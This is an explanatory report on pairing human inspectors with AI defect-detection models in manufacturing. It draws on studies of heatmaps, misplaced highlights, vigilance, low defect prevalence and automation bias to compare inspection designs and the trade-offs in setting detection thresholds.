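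However, most of the misses in review-only inspection come from the inspectors. Of the 14.5 defective parts that get through, the model failed to flag five, and inspectors saw the other 9.5 and dismissed the flag. Rejecting every flagged part avoids the inspectors' misses, so it catches the most defects of any design in the table. Reviewers save about 445 good parts a day but let through 9.5 defective ones, which is about 47 good parts saved for each miss. If a miss costs the plant more than losing 47 good parts, the plant would do better to reject every flagged part, even before counting the reviewers' wages.

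Having a second reviewer check the dismissed flags may be a better use of time than searching everything else. Of the 455 dismissed parts, 9.5 are defective. A second reviewer who is as good as the first, and makes mistakes independently, would recover about 8.5 of the defective parts and reject 45 more good ones, bringing the totals to 94 defective parts caught and 94 good parts rejected. The fault rate effect applies here too, since only 2 percent of the dismissed parts are defective. But even a second reviewer who recovered only half of the defective parts would find more of them in these 455 parts than a full search finds in the other 9,410.

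The 90 percent confirmation rate is an assumption, and it might be too high. Pesante and colleagues had twelve college students judge square plates on a screen. Each session had 500 plates, and 200 of them had a speck or scratch over the size limit. The specks and scratches were easy to find but hard to judge, because each was above or below the limit by the smallest difference that the participant could notice. The students were reluctant to reject plates, even though the researchers had told them to weigh both kinds of error equally.

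The students' average sensitivity and threshold imply that they caught roughly 81 percent of the bad plates and rejected 1.4 percent of the acceptable ones. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, they would have missed about 6 percent of the bad plates and rejected about 6 percent of the acceptable ones. At an 81 percent confirmation rate, review-only inspection on the example line would catch 77 defective parts, fewer than people catch unaided. The students had no inspection experience and saw only borderline cases, so trained inspectors should do better on an ordinary mix of defects. Still, instructions alone did not produce the threshold the researchers wanted. See and colleagues observe that any weakness in human decisions matters more once a machine has taken over the search.

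### When people and the model miss the same defects

The gain from full double inspection depends on the five unflagged defects being no harder for people to find than the other 95. They may well be harder, because people and models can struggle with the same defects. This is also why capture-recapture estimates tend to be too low.

If people miss a share *m*ₚ of all defects and the model misses a share *m*ₘ, the share that both miss is

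*m*ₚ × *m*ₘ + cov

where cov is the covariance from the capture-recapture formula, which is zero if the misses are independent. With miss rates of 20 and 5 percent, independence leaves one defective part in 100 that nobody finds. If every defect that the model misses is also one that people miss, it leaves five.

The table shows how this affects both full double inspection and a design in which inspectors and the model separately inspect every part, and the line rejects any part that either rejects.

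| Overlap of misses | Unflagged defects people find (of 5) | Caught when people review the flags | Caught when either can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find everything the model misses | 5 | 90.5 | 100 |
| Independent | 4 | 89.5 | 99 |
| People miss everything the model misses | 0 | 85.5 | 95 |

In the bottom row, inspectors check 9,410 unflagged parts a day, reject 188 good ones and catch no defects that the model missed. Letting either the model or an inspector reject a part raises the number of good parts lost from 495 to about 683, whether or not this catches more defects. Requiring both to reject a part separately would cut the loss to about 10 good parts, but would catch only 76 defective ones if their misses are independent.

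A plant cannot learn why inspectors miss unflagged defects by counting the ones they find. Inspectors who find one in five could be paying little attention, or they could be searching hard for defects that are almost invisible. More breaks might help inattentive inspectors but would do little when defects are hard to see, where better lighting or a different camera is more promising.

To tell the two apart, the plant can mix defective parts that the model is known to miss into a normal batch and have people inspect it without seeing the model's flags. This takes many defective parts. Out of 300, the model would miss about 15. If inspectors found 12 of those 15, their estimated detection rate for these defects would be 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 52 to 96 percent.

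### How readily the model should raise a flag

Jiang and colleagues also varied the computer's bias towards one kind of error, and the "risky" system had the best accuracy. The study's abstract does not define "risky". In signal detection research, a risky observer reports a defect on weaker evidence than a conservative one does, so the best computer would have given more false alarms and missed fewer defects. But someone in a factory could easily take a "risky" machine to be one that lets defects through, so the result is too ambiguous to use for setting a threshold.

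The arithmetic does support a low threshold when people review only the flags, since they can dismiss a false flag but cannot recover a defect they never see. The example model's error rates imply a *d′* of about 3.3. Moving its threshold, while inspectors go on confirming 90 percent of true flags, gives these results:

| Model's threshold | Defective parts flagged | Good parts flagged | Caught, review-only | Caught, full double inspection |
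|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 98 | about 1,070 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| 1.64 | 95 | 495 | 85.5 | 89.5 |
| 2.33 | 83 | 99 | 74.9 | 88.3 |

At the highest threshold, review-only inspection catches fewer defects than people did without the model, even though nearly half of the flags are true. The results of full double inspection depend far less on the threshold, provided that people search the unflagged parts as effectively as they did before and don't miss the same defects as the model.

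At the low threshold of 1.24, though, only one flag in twelve is true. If seeing so many false flags lowers the confirmation rate from 90 to 87 percent, the whole gain over the middle threshold disappears. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), who studied simulated baggage screening, cite evidence that people can be more inclined to disregard an aid that gives false alarms than one that misses things. A plant should therefore measure the confirmation rate at each threshold it tries.

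### Turbine disks at GE Aerospace

GE Aerospace, the jet engine maker, now uses machines to capture images of the nickel-based disks that hold the blades of an engine's high-pressure turbine. Human inspectors then decide whether each mark on a used disk means accepting, repairing or rejecting it. Inspectors used to work with a flashlight and a mirror, sometimes staring at the same part for 8 to 12 hours a day, according to the company article *We Spy With Our Little Eyes* (Norris, 2024).

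In the new system, two robot arms carry optical scanners over the whole surface of the disk, including its interior. *Dance of the White Light Robots* (Norris, 2026) reports that the company first deployed it in a repair shop in autumn 2024, after five years of development. Software analyses the images, assigns a numerical value to each dent, crack or patch of corrosion, and stores the results with the disk's serial number. The inspector can do another job while the robots scan, then comes back to "examine the screen and make the call".

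In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, GE has almost completely automated information acquisition and left the decision with people. Who does the search is less clear. Aviation Week's *GE To Launch Emerging MRO Technologies At New Acceleration Center* contrasts the system with having a person interpret the defects, which suggests that the software does much of the searching. If inspectors look only at the anomalies the software lists, this is review-only inspection, and no one will see a crack missing from the list. If they look through all the images, it is closer to full double inspection. In its articles, GE does not specify which method it uses or give miss or false alarm rates, so its claims of greater speed and consistency are not evidence that the robots have reduced the number of missed cracks.

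Working from a screen also changes the decision. The FAA's rivet inspectors leaned in for another view, but an inspector judging a recorded image has to go back to the disk for one, so a plant that copies this design should make that easy. However, a second person can check a verdict later using the stored images, which a flashlight inspection does not allow.

GE said in 2024 that inspecting aircraft parts would always be too important to automate completely, but it does give software part of the search. GE Aerospace's AI-based Blade Inspection Tool guides which images of turbine blades technicians inspect. Avio Aero's *AI-assisted Computed Tomography (CT) inspection in production for GE9X turbine blades* (2026) reports that software now supports the review of X-ray scans in production at an Italian plant that 3D-prints blades. When a tool selects the images, its miss rate has to include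 the damaged blades whose images it never showed to a technician.

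## Showing the model's findings to the inspector

In the calculations for the example line, inspectors confirmed 90 percent of the model's true flags. On a real line, that figure depends partly on the review screen. An inspector who learns only that the model suspects a defect still has to find it. A mark on the image shows the inspector where to look, but it may be in the wrong place.

### What the screen can show

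| Display | What the inspector sees | What the inspector still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Defective" or "good" for the whole part | Find the defect, if there is one, and judge it |
| Score | A number for the whole part, such as 62 out of 100 | The same, knowing how strongly the model suspects a defect |
| Heatmap | Colours over the image, brightest where the model finds the part most suspicious | Judge the bright areas and look for defects elsewhere |
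| Box | An outline around the suspected defect | Judge what is in the box and look for defects elsewhere |
| List | Proposed defects, one after another | Confirm, correct or dismiss each one and add any that are missing |

The designer also decides whether inspectors see the model's finding before or after judging the part themselves, and whether a picture of a good part stays in view.

Inspectors can easily read too much into a heatmap. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) studies how well people feel they understand such displays. Its sample explanation of a circuit-board heatmap includes the caution that the colours show where the model detected an anomaly, but not why it occurred or what type of defect it is.

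### Scores and heatmaps in a Siemens factory

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a heatmap and a score together help inspectors more than a score alone. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each judged images of the same 200 printed circuit boards, of which 28 had defects such as a missing or wrong component.

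All the workers saw a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes, but not how often it did. Twenty-six workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap. Everyone had a picture of a good board for comparison and 35 minutes for the whole task, or about ten seconds per image.

| | Workers with score alone | Workers with score and heatmap | Model alone |
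|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Good boards rejected | about 4.8% | about 0.4% | 1.7% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards caught and the share of good boards accepted. The workers' false alarm rates in the last row can be calculated from the two rows above.

Workers who had only the score did worse than the model on both kinds of error. Those with heatmaps caught as many defects as the model and rejected fewer good boards. At these rates, workers on the example line would miss 18 defects and reject about 475 good parts a day with scores alone, but miss 7 and reject about 40 with heatmaps. The model alone would also miss 7 but reject about 170 good parts. Workers with heatmaps beat the model by only 0.7 points in balanced accuracy, but they would reject about 130 fewer good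 parts a day. That saving could be useful, although the model's false alarm rate comes from only three boards.

The abstract reports a fivefold drop in the median error rate, while the mean error rate fell about threefold, from 11.4 to 3.7 percent. Of the 26 workers who saw heatmaps, 19 did better than the model.

The score-only group did worse largely because they overruled the model more often when it was right. They disagreed with 6.5 percent of its correct verdicts, while the heatmap group disagreed with 1.4 percent. The model flagged 26 of the 28 defective boards. The published rates show that workers with heatmaps confirmed about 93 percent of those flags, and workers with scores alone confirmed between 81 and 83 percent.

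At those confirmation rates, review-only inspection on the example line would catch about 88 defective parts with heatmaps and about 78 with scores alone. Unaided inspectors catch 80. Scores alone probably do worse than heatmaps because a low score doesn't show where to look. A worker who searches a crowded circuit board and finds nothing has to decide whether to trust the score or their own inspection.

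Heatmaps also seemed to help workers notice the model's mistakes. Workers who saw them overruled 96.9 percent of the model's wrong verdicts, against 86.4 percent in the other group. But the model was wrong about only five boards, with two misses and three false alarms, so these percentages are weak evidence about other kinds of mistake. Both groups took about five seconds per image, so the heatmaps did not slow workers down.

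The main analysis excluded the six workers who ran out of time, five of whom were in the score-only group. Heatmaps had a similar advantage when the analysis included everyone it had excluded, 8.1 points of balanced accuracy instead of 7.7.

The factory experiment had no group working without the model, so it can't show whether the score helped the workers or distracted them. Senoner and colleagues included such a group when they repeated the task online with 430 people who were not inspectors. Balanced accuracy was 72.4 percent without the model, 81.4 percent with its score, and 87.6 percent with both the score and a heatmap. Even with heatmaps, these beginners were well below the accuracy of the model working alone, so a plant that gave this screen to untrained staff could get worse results than if it had simply followed the model.

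### Radiologists and wrong advice

The same paper reports a second experiment, in which 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 percent, but the groups with and without heatmaps both found 90.4 percent of the lesions. The gain came entirely from a drop in false alarms, from about 32 to 23 percent of the images without lesions.

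Radiologists followed the model's correct advice 82.1 percent of the time with heatmaps and 72.4 percent without them. But they also overruled its wrong advice less often with heatmaps, 50.8 percent of the time compared with 57.7 percent. The second difference may be due to chance, because the model was wrong on only five images and the paper reports no significance test for it.

Heatmaps might make wrong advice harder to reject on X-rays than on circuit boards, plausibly because healthy chests differ from one another while good boards of one type all look the same. A worker can compare the bright area on a board with the reference picture and see that nothing is wrong. On a chest X-ray, a faint shadow under a bright patch may start to look like a lesion. Sound castings and welds also vary, so the radiologists' results may be a better guide than the Siemens results for plants that inspect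 them.

### Highlights in the wrong place

A model can correctly identify a part as defective but highlight the wrong spot. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) tested the effects of this in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, using a simulated model so that they could control its errors.

Thirty people from a university participant pool looked at images of a chocolate mould with 81 bars and decided whether any bar was faulty. Before each image, they saw the model's classification for 1.5 seconds. They then had up to five seconds to answer. In half of the trials with the model, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

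Two thirds of the moulds had a fault. The advice was fully correct in 70 percent of trials. Missed faults, false alarms and *misplaced highlights* each occurred in 10 percent. In a misplaced highlight, the verdict of "faulty" was correct but the box surrounded an intact bar. The verdict was therefore right in 80 percent of trials.

Some faults in the first experiment were much easier to see than others. For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 30 new participants, made the lighting uniform and used only fractures, the hardest fault to spot. They also removed the option to view a picture of an intact mould. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

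| Model's advice | Experiment 1, verdict only | Experiment 1, with boxes | Experiment 2, verdict only | Experiment 2, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault correctly reported | 19.3 | 5.0 | 32.7 | 1.9 |
| Good mould correctly reported | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Fault reported, box misplaced | 17.2 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 54.1 |
| Fault missed | 23.3 | 25.9 | 43.1 | 50.9 |
| False alarm | 7.9 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
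| All trials | 14.3 | 8.7 | 24.3 | 12.5 |

In the verdict-only columns, the misplaced-box row covers matching trials without boxes. Boxes greatly reduced errors when they surrounded the fault and increased them when they surrounded something else. No other kind of trial showed a significant change in error rate. Overall, boxes cut the average answer time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds in the first experiment and from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds in the second.

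The first experiment also included trials without any advice, in which participants made about as many errors as with the verdict alone. They made fewer errors with boxes. This fits the Siemens result, in which workers made much better use of the model once they could see where it had marked a possible defect.

Eye tracking showed that misplaced boxes caused errors by narrowing people's attention around the box, an effect researchers call *attentional tunnelling*. In the second experiment, people searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds when a box was in the wrong place, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the actual fault in 53.6 percent of trials with a misplaced box and 74.9 percent of trials without a box. In the first experiment, a misplaced box reduced search time from 1.2 to 0.7 seconds and looks at the fault from 85.8 to 75.5 percent.

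These participants seem to have looked in the box, seen an intact bar and concluded that the whole mould was good. They were not trusting the model blindly, because accepting its verdict without looking would have led them to correctly reject the faulty mould. When the model had raised a false alarm, the same shortcut gave them the right answer faster. An inspector cannot tell the two cases apart without searching the rest of the part.

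With the model's boxes displayed, people made about as many errors when the box was misplaced as when the model missed the fault. A misplaced box therefore cancelled most of the benefit of the model's correct verdict.

In the second experiment, a correct box prevented about 31 errors per 100 reported faults, and a misplaced one added about 25. At those rates, boxes would reduce total errors on reported faults as long as fewer than about 55 percent were misplaced. The first experiment gives a limit of 58 percent. These rough estimates assume that people react to a misplaced box the same way however rare it is. Earlier studies reviewed by Müller and colleagues suggest that they may not, because people rely more on cues that are usually right.

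### Why the two papers seem to disagree

In both the Siemens paper and the chocolate paper, showing inspectors where the model suspected a defect cut overall errors by roughly half or more. The Siemens paper presents heatmaps as a clear improvement, while the chocolate paper warns about their drawbacks. The chocolate experiments reported results separately for each kind of model error, which revealed a drawback that an average can hide.

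If the heatmap pointed to the wrong component on one or two of the 28 defective Siemens boards, the effect would be hard to see in the totals. Senoner and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Workers with heatmaps dismissed an average of about two correct flags each, and misplaced highlights could explain some of those dismissals.

Several other differences could have made misplaced highlights more harmful in the chocolate study:

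| | Siemens experiment | Chocolate experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Factory workers with 13.8 years' experience on average | People from a university participant pool |
| Model | Real, with wrong verdicts on 2.5% of images | Simulated, with faulty advice in 30% of trials |
| Defective images | 14% | About 66% |
| Time allowed | About 10 seconds per image | 5 seconds per image |
| Highlight | Heatmap, which can have several bright areas | One box |
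| Picture of a good product | Always in view | On request in the first experiment, absent in the second |

The high fault rate in the chocolate study makes its results hard to apply to full double inspection, where nearly every part is good. People who expect a fault in most images have a reason to keep looking after finding a box with no fault in it. Inspectors on a line with 1 percent defects might give up sooner. Inspectors see a higher fault rate in review-only inspection. About 16 percent of flagged parts on the example line are defective, close to the 14 percent in the Siemens test.

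Based on these papers, the screen should show where the model suspects a defect, because inspectors who see only a score or verdict leave too many correct flags unconfirmed. The plant should also count misplaced highlights as a separate kind of model error, since neither the miss rate nor the false alarm rate includes them.

The average effect may also hide differences between inspectors. Müller and colleagues describe mammography research in which cues helped weaker readers but made the strongest ones worse. A plant testing a new screen should therefore compare results with and without highlights for each inspector, not just for the team.

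### Strong cues and reference pictures

The form of a cue affects how readily people follow it. In an earlier radiology study that Müller and colleagues cite, complete circles around suspected tumours helped people detect tumours inside them more than broken outlines did. The complete circles also made people worse at finding tumours outside them.

*Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) found a similar trade-off with an augmented-reality headset, which adds images to the wearer's view of the room. Fifty-six students searched among 48 toy-brick objects for one they had just seen in a picture. In some trials, an arrow pointed to the supposed target. In others, the headset kept the picture in view but gave no location. A third cue marked the location on a small map.

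For half of the students, about one cue in six was wrong. In those cases, a similar object stood in the target's place, and the right answer was that the target was absent. With the arrow, accuracy was 89 percent when the cue was right and 13 percent when it was wrong. With the picture, it was 80 percent and 43 percent, although the paper also gives the 43 percent figure as 57 percent. The map produced almost the same drop as the arrow. Without any cue, accuracy was about 65 percent.

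Students who noticed that the arrow was wrong took 41 seconds on average, while those who followed it took 11. Checking the arrow was slow and relied on memory, because the picture of the target had disappeared by then.

If one cue in six is wrong, these figures imply an average accuracy of about 76 percent with the arrow and 74 or 76 percent with the picture, depending on which of the paper's figures is correct. The arrow was also about 15 seconds faster, so it would be the better choice unless wrong cues led to especially serious errors.

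The students accepted a wrong cue because it pointed to something that looked right, whereas the inspectors in the chocolate study rejected a correct verdict because the box contained nothing suspicious. A misplaced highlight may therefore cause an inspector to confirm a nonexistent defect on a part with many harmless scratches, but it is more likely to make them miss a real defect on an otherwise clean part.

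A reference picture beside the highlighted area might reduce the first kind of mistake, because the inspector would not have to compare from memory. It would help less with the second, since comparing an intact bar with a picture of an intact bar only confirms that the highlighted area has no defect. None of these experiments isolates the effect of a reference picture, because Warden and colleagues did not combine the picture with the arrow, and everyone in the Siemens experiment had a picture.

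### Testing the highlights

A plant can measure how often highlights are misplaced before inspectors start using them. It runs the model on a test set in which someone has outlined the defects, then counts the flagged parts where the box or the brightest area is over the defect. Suppose the example model flags 95 of the 100 defective parts but highlights the right place on only 90. In full double inspection, the five parts with misplaced highlights may be about as hard to catch as the five the model missed.

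*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) proposes a broader check. The plant first decides whether the heatmap is meant to help an inspector find a defect or help an engineer understand the model, because the two uses call for different criteria. It then measures the model's accuracy, chooses a heatmap method that suits the type of network, and tests the heatmaps by altering parts of the image and by comparing the heatmaps with random ones. If covering the area the heatmap highlights barely changes the model's score, the heatmap does not show what the score depended on.

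A heatmap can pass that test and still mislead an inspector. If a model rejects a cracked part because of a reflection beside the crack, a heatmap that accurately shows what the model relied on will highlight the reflection. Heatmaps shown to inspectors therefore need to pass the location test as well.

The areas a heatmap highlights can also depend on the method used to produce it. Senoner and colleagues compared the heatmaps in their X-ray study with those from two other methods applied to the same model. The correlation was 0.92 with one and 0.63 with the other, where 1 would mean identical patterns. They considered the maps similar overall, but maps with a correlation of 0.63 can still have bright areas in different places.

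### Showing more when the model is less sure

Highlights on every part may clutter the screen, particularly on a fast line. *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* (Aharari, 2026) proposes adjusting the amount of detail to the model's confidence and the cost of a mistake. Above a confidence of about 0.9, the inspector sees only the verdict and a few figures. Between 0.6 and 0.9, faint highlights appear, and the inspector can open further details. Below 0.6, the screen automatically shows locations, measurements and notes on uncertainty. If a mistake would be costly, the screen shows these details automatically at any confidence up to 0.9.

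The paper presents two screen designs, one for trays of frozen seafood and one for colour-changing oxygen indicators in packaged food. It outlines how to evaluate them but reports no test of the adaptive screens with users.

The Siemens results are a reason to be wary of the top tier. If inspectors see only "defective" for the parts the model is most confident about, they may dismiss correct flags because they can't find the defect. They would also have the least evidence for spotting the model's confident mistakes, even when a mistake is costly. It would be safer to show the location of every suspected defect and save space by hiding details on parts the model classifies as good.

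### Judging before seeing the finding

Inspectors could judge each part before the screen shows the model's finding, so that they search the whole part without a highlight narrowing their attention. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) report that measures that make people think before accepting advice can reduce overreliance on AI. Senoner and colleagues list that study among those that used non-experts, often on simplified tasks. Participants in Senoner and colleagues' own experiments and in the chocolate experiments were not asked to judge first.

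Suppose inspectors on the example line judge all 10,000 parts, keep their own rejections, and then recheck the parts that only the model flagged. Their first pass catches 80 of the 100 defective parts. If people and the model miss defects independently, the model flags 19 of the 20 that inspectors missed, along with about 485 good parts that inspectors accepted. Rechecking these 504 parts takes about 42 minutes at five seconds each.

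The result depends on how often inspectors change their minds:

| Share of the 19 missed defects that inspectors accept on a second look | Defective parts caught |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 97 |
| 50% | 89.5 |
| 25% | about 85 |

Full double inspection with the flags in view from the start also catches 89.5 defects at best. Having inspectors judge each part before seeing the flags catches more only if they reverse more than half of their misses. They might be reluctant to, having just declared the part good. False rejects would be similar, at about 247 a day instead of 238, if inspectors wrongly accept 10 percent of the false flags.

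When inspectors judge each part before seeing the model's findings, the plant can also use their first verdicts for a capture-recapture estimate and count how often they changed a correct verdict to a wrong one after seeing a finding. A plant that can't search every part by eye could collect the same information by hiding the findings on a random sample of parts.

### Lists of findings and Sandia's ceramic parts

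When a part may have several defects, the screen can list them for the inspector to work through. Sandia National Laboratories is introducing such a screen for ceramic components of nuclear weapons, as Buntz (2026) describes in *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections*. Inspectors have traditionally spent up to an hour examining each part under a microscope for cracks, chips and voids.

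In the new system, optical and acoustic equipment takes the images, and an anomaly detector highlights unusual areas. A web application shows the raw image and the highlighted version side by side. Inspectors can zoom in, take measurements, and confirm or override each finding. They can also label a finding, for example as a crack, and these labels provide data for later training.

Showing the two images side by side keeps the colours from hiding the defect. Müller and colleagues chose boxes for their experiments partly to avoid this problem, and the Siemens screens used semi-transparent colours. With separate images, the inspector has to find the same spot in both, which would be easier if the two zoomed and moved together.

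The application sorts findings by anomaly score, with the most suspicious first, so the first finding may be enough for the inspector to reject the part. Under the old method, an inspector could spend 45 minutes on a part before finding a defect on the last side.

The order saves less time on good parts, and it has a risk similar to that of a misplaced box. If the top finding is a harmless stain and the second is a crack, an inspector who dismisses the stain and passes the part will miss the crack. The screen could prevent this by requiring the inspector to judge every finding above the threshold before passing the part.

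A list should also make it easy to add defects that the model missed. For instance, Szklarzewski and colleagues' inspectors can redraw the model's regions. Inspectors may still stop looking too soon. Müller and colleagues mention another of their experiments, in which a small group of participants stopped searching once the model had highlighted one fault. Stopping early hardly matters if one defect is enough to scrap the part, but it matters a great deal in repair work, where a second crack needs its own decision.

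Sandia National Laboratories aims to detect more than 99 percent of defects and to cut inspection time from an hour to minutes. Its article *AI’s eyes to help with component inspections* describes equipment and procedures that staff were still putting in place. Inspectors make the final decision. If neither the model nor the inspector can identify a finding, staff take the part off the line and examine it by hand or send it to an engineer.

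## Keeping inspectors attentive and their trust accurate

The Siemens workers used their heatmaps for at most 35 minutes. As inspectors get used to a model over months, their attention and trust may change in ways that a short test can't show. Much of the evidence on this comes from airports, where software marks possible explosives in X-ray images of bags and researchers have tested working security officers, known as screeners.

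### Attention during long sessions

*Vigilance* is the ability to stay alert for rare signals. In laboratory tests, people often start missing more signals after about 15 minutes. See and colleagues warn that automation may make this worse, because an inspector who used to search actively now mostly supervises a machine. European rules let screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) suggest that this limit came from laboratory research on vigilance rather than studies of baggage screening.

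Most inspection differs from those laboratory tests. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in the tests appear only briefly, while a medical or X-ray image stays in view until the viewer moves on. A moment's inattention can make someone miss a flash of light, but it may only slow down an inspector looking at a still picture. Inspecting parts as they go by on a conveyor is closer to the laboratory tests.

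Buser and colleagues ran a four-month trial at an international airport in which 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time and 19 worked for about 20 minutes. The airport measured detection with *threat image projection*, software that inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into images of real bags and records whether the screener finds them. The screeners working longer sessions found 85.5 percent of the inserted threats, and those working shorter sessions found 85.7 percent.

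In the long sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners had to check many images a minute. An earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues cite, found the same pattern. Above 5.4 images a minute, detection dropped from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and to 87 percent after 30.

At every pace, screeners became slightly faster and rejected fewer bags as a session went on. Buser and colleagues think people save effort by deciding sooner, which produces more "nothing there" verdicts. A plant can watch for the same drift in its inspectors' decision times and rejection rates without knowing which parts are actually defective. The drift is only a warning sign, because screeners' detection held up at an ordinary pace despite it.

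On the example line, inspectors take about 49 minutes a day to review the 590 flagged parts at five seconds each, so session length is hardly a concern if they review only those parts. Searching the 9,410 unflagged parts at the same pace takes 13 hours, or about 20 sessions of 40 minutes.

### Why people miss rare defects

People also miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare, even if they aren't tired. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent.

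*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded stronger evidence before reporting one (a higher threshold *c*, in signal detection theory), but their ability to tell targets from other things (*d′*) hardly changed. The shift in threshold was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, although smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices, so factory inspectors are probably affected too.

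Part of this shift is sensible behaviour for someone who wants to make as few errors as possible. The threshold that minimises the total number of errors is

*c* = *d′*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *d′*

where *p* is the defect rate. For the example line's inspectors, with a *d′* of about 2.9, this gives 1.45 if half the parts are defective, and they would miss about 7 percent of the defects. At the line's real defect rate of 1 percent it gives about 3.03. They would then miss about 56 of the 100 defective parts and reject about 12 good ones, which is 68 errors a day instead of the present 218.

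The inspectors' actual threshold of 2.05 is best if a miss costs about 17 times as much as a false reject. Inspectors who have never been told what a miss costs have no reason to choose that threshold. Telling them may help, though the students in Pesante and colleagues' study stayed reluctant to reject plates despite clear instructions.

People who rarely see a target may also get into the habit of answering "absent" too quickly, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. A button that undoes the last verdict would let inspectors correct some of these mistakes.

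A model changes how common defects are in the parts people see. On the example line, reviewers of flagged parts see a defect about every half minute, while only one unflagged part in 1,882 is defective. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used rates between 2 and 5 percent, so they don't provide a reliable miss rate for inspectors searching unflagged parts.

### Trusting flags and trusting silence

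Working with a model involves two kinds of trust. An inspector may follow a flag, which researchers call *compliance*, or may pass a part because the model has left it unflagged. *Reliance* covers both: it is how far an inspector's judgement follows the model's, whether or not the model is right. False alarms give inspectors a reason to doubt flags, and misses give them a reason to doubt silence. Moving the model's threshold improves one at the expense of the other:

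| Model's threshold | Share of flags that are true | Share of unflagged parts that are defective |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 1 in 12 | 1 in about 4,400 |
| 1.64 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 1,882 |
| 2.33 | nearly 1 in 2 | 1 in about 580 |

### False alarms and dismissed flags

At the middle threshold, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without looking would be right 84 percent of the time. People who get many false alarms may start to ignore true ones too, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*.

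Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners with simulated explosives detectors of differing reliability. When only three in ten alarms were true, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets.

The example model's flags are true even less often. Suppose 20 of its 95 true flags mark hard-to-judge defects, and reviewers confirm half of those and 90 percent of the rest. Review-only inspection then catches 77.5 defective parts, fewer than the 80 that people catch without the model. In general, the model's benefit is gone once reviewers confirm only 84 percent of all true flags, down from 90 percent.

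The Siemens workers with heatmaps confirmed about 93 percent of the model's correct flags, but nine in ten of the flags they reviewed were correct. Workers may confirm a much smaller share of correct flags when five flags in six are false.

A factory reviewer with a picture of a good part can dismiss many false flags at a glance, which is an advantage over airport screening. So the airport result applies better to borderline defects, which take some thought to dismiss.

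Hügli and colleagues recommend giving people clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of the alarms are true. For half of its alarms to be true while it still flags 95 defective parts, the example model would need a *d′* of about 4.0 instead of 3.3, which might require better images or more training data.

The instruction could be that nobody may dismiss a flag from the screen alone. In a later study, *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) recommend that airports send every bag with an alarm to a second search. On the example line, a one-minute closer check of each flagged part would take almost ten hours a day. A plant could limit the rule to the types of defect that reviewers most often dismiss wrongly.

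### Parts the model leaves unflagged

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking. Inspectors who search unflagged parts get little encouragement to keep it up, because at five seconds a part they come across a defective one only about every two and a half hours. Seven out of eight 20-minute sessions contain none. A better model would give inspectors even less encouragement to search. If it flagged 99 of the 100 defective parts, there would be one unflagged defect in 13 hours of searching.

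Airport screeners in Huegli and colleagues' experiment kept searching bags that a simulated detector had not flagged. The analysis covered 99 working screeners, who each looked for bombs, guns and knives in 534 images of bags. The detector flagged 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 false alarms. Depending on the group, screeners found 90 to 93 percent of the bombs. Even if they confirmed every true alarm, they must have found at least 60 percent of the 16 bombs that the detector missed.

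Huegli and colleagues argue that screeners can't become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct. If so, their result is weaker evidence about a much more reliable model. A quarter of the images contained a threat, and the session lasted about 90 minutes. Every group had the detector, so nobody knows how many of the 16 bombs the screeners would have found without it.

The second chocolate-mould experiment hints that people are more likely to miss a fault when the model does not report it. Without boxes, participants missed 43 percent of the faults that the model had not reported and 33 percent of those it had. Workload probably matters too. Buser and colleagues cite two studies in which people relied more on automation when they were busy.

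A model's alarms can also make an inspector more likely to miss things the model wasn't built to detect. Huegli and colleagues used a detector built to find only explosives. In one group, its false alarms fell on bags without any threat. In the other two, some or all of them fell on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and screeners' detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower. At most half of the knife images carried a false alarm, so if only those images were affected, the detection rate on them fell by 16 points or more. Similarly, a crack detector that flags a stain could make an inspector less likely to notice a dent on the same part.

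### What accurate trust means and how to measure it

Trust is accurate when inspectors rely on the model only as much as its real accuracy for each type of defect justifies. Suppose that 80 of the example line's 100 defective parts have scratches and 20 have dents, and that the model flags 79 of the scratched parts and 16 of the dented ones. It misses about 1 percent of scratches and 20 percent of dents. Inspectors with accurate trust would focus on dents when checking unflagged parts. Inspectors who know only that the model catches 95 percent of defects would not know to do this.

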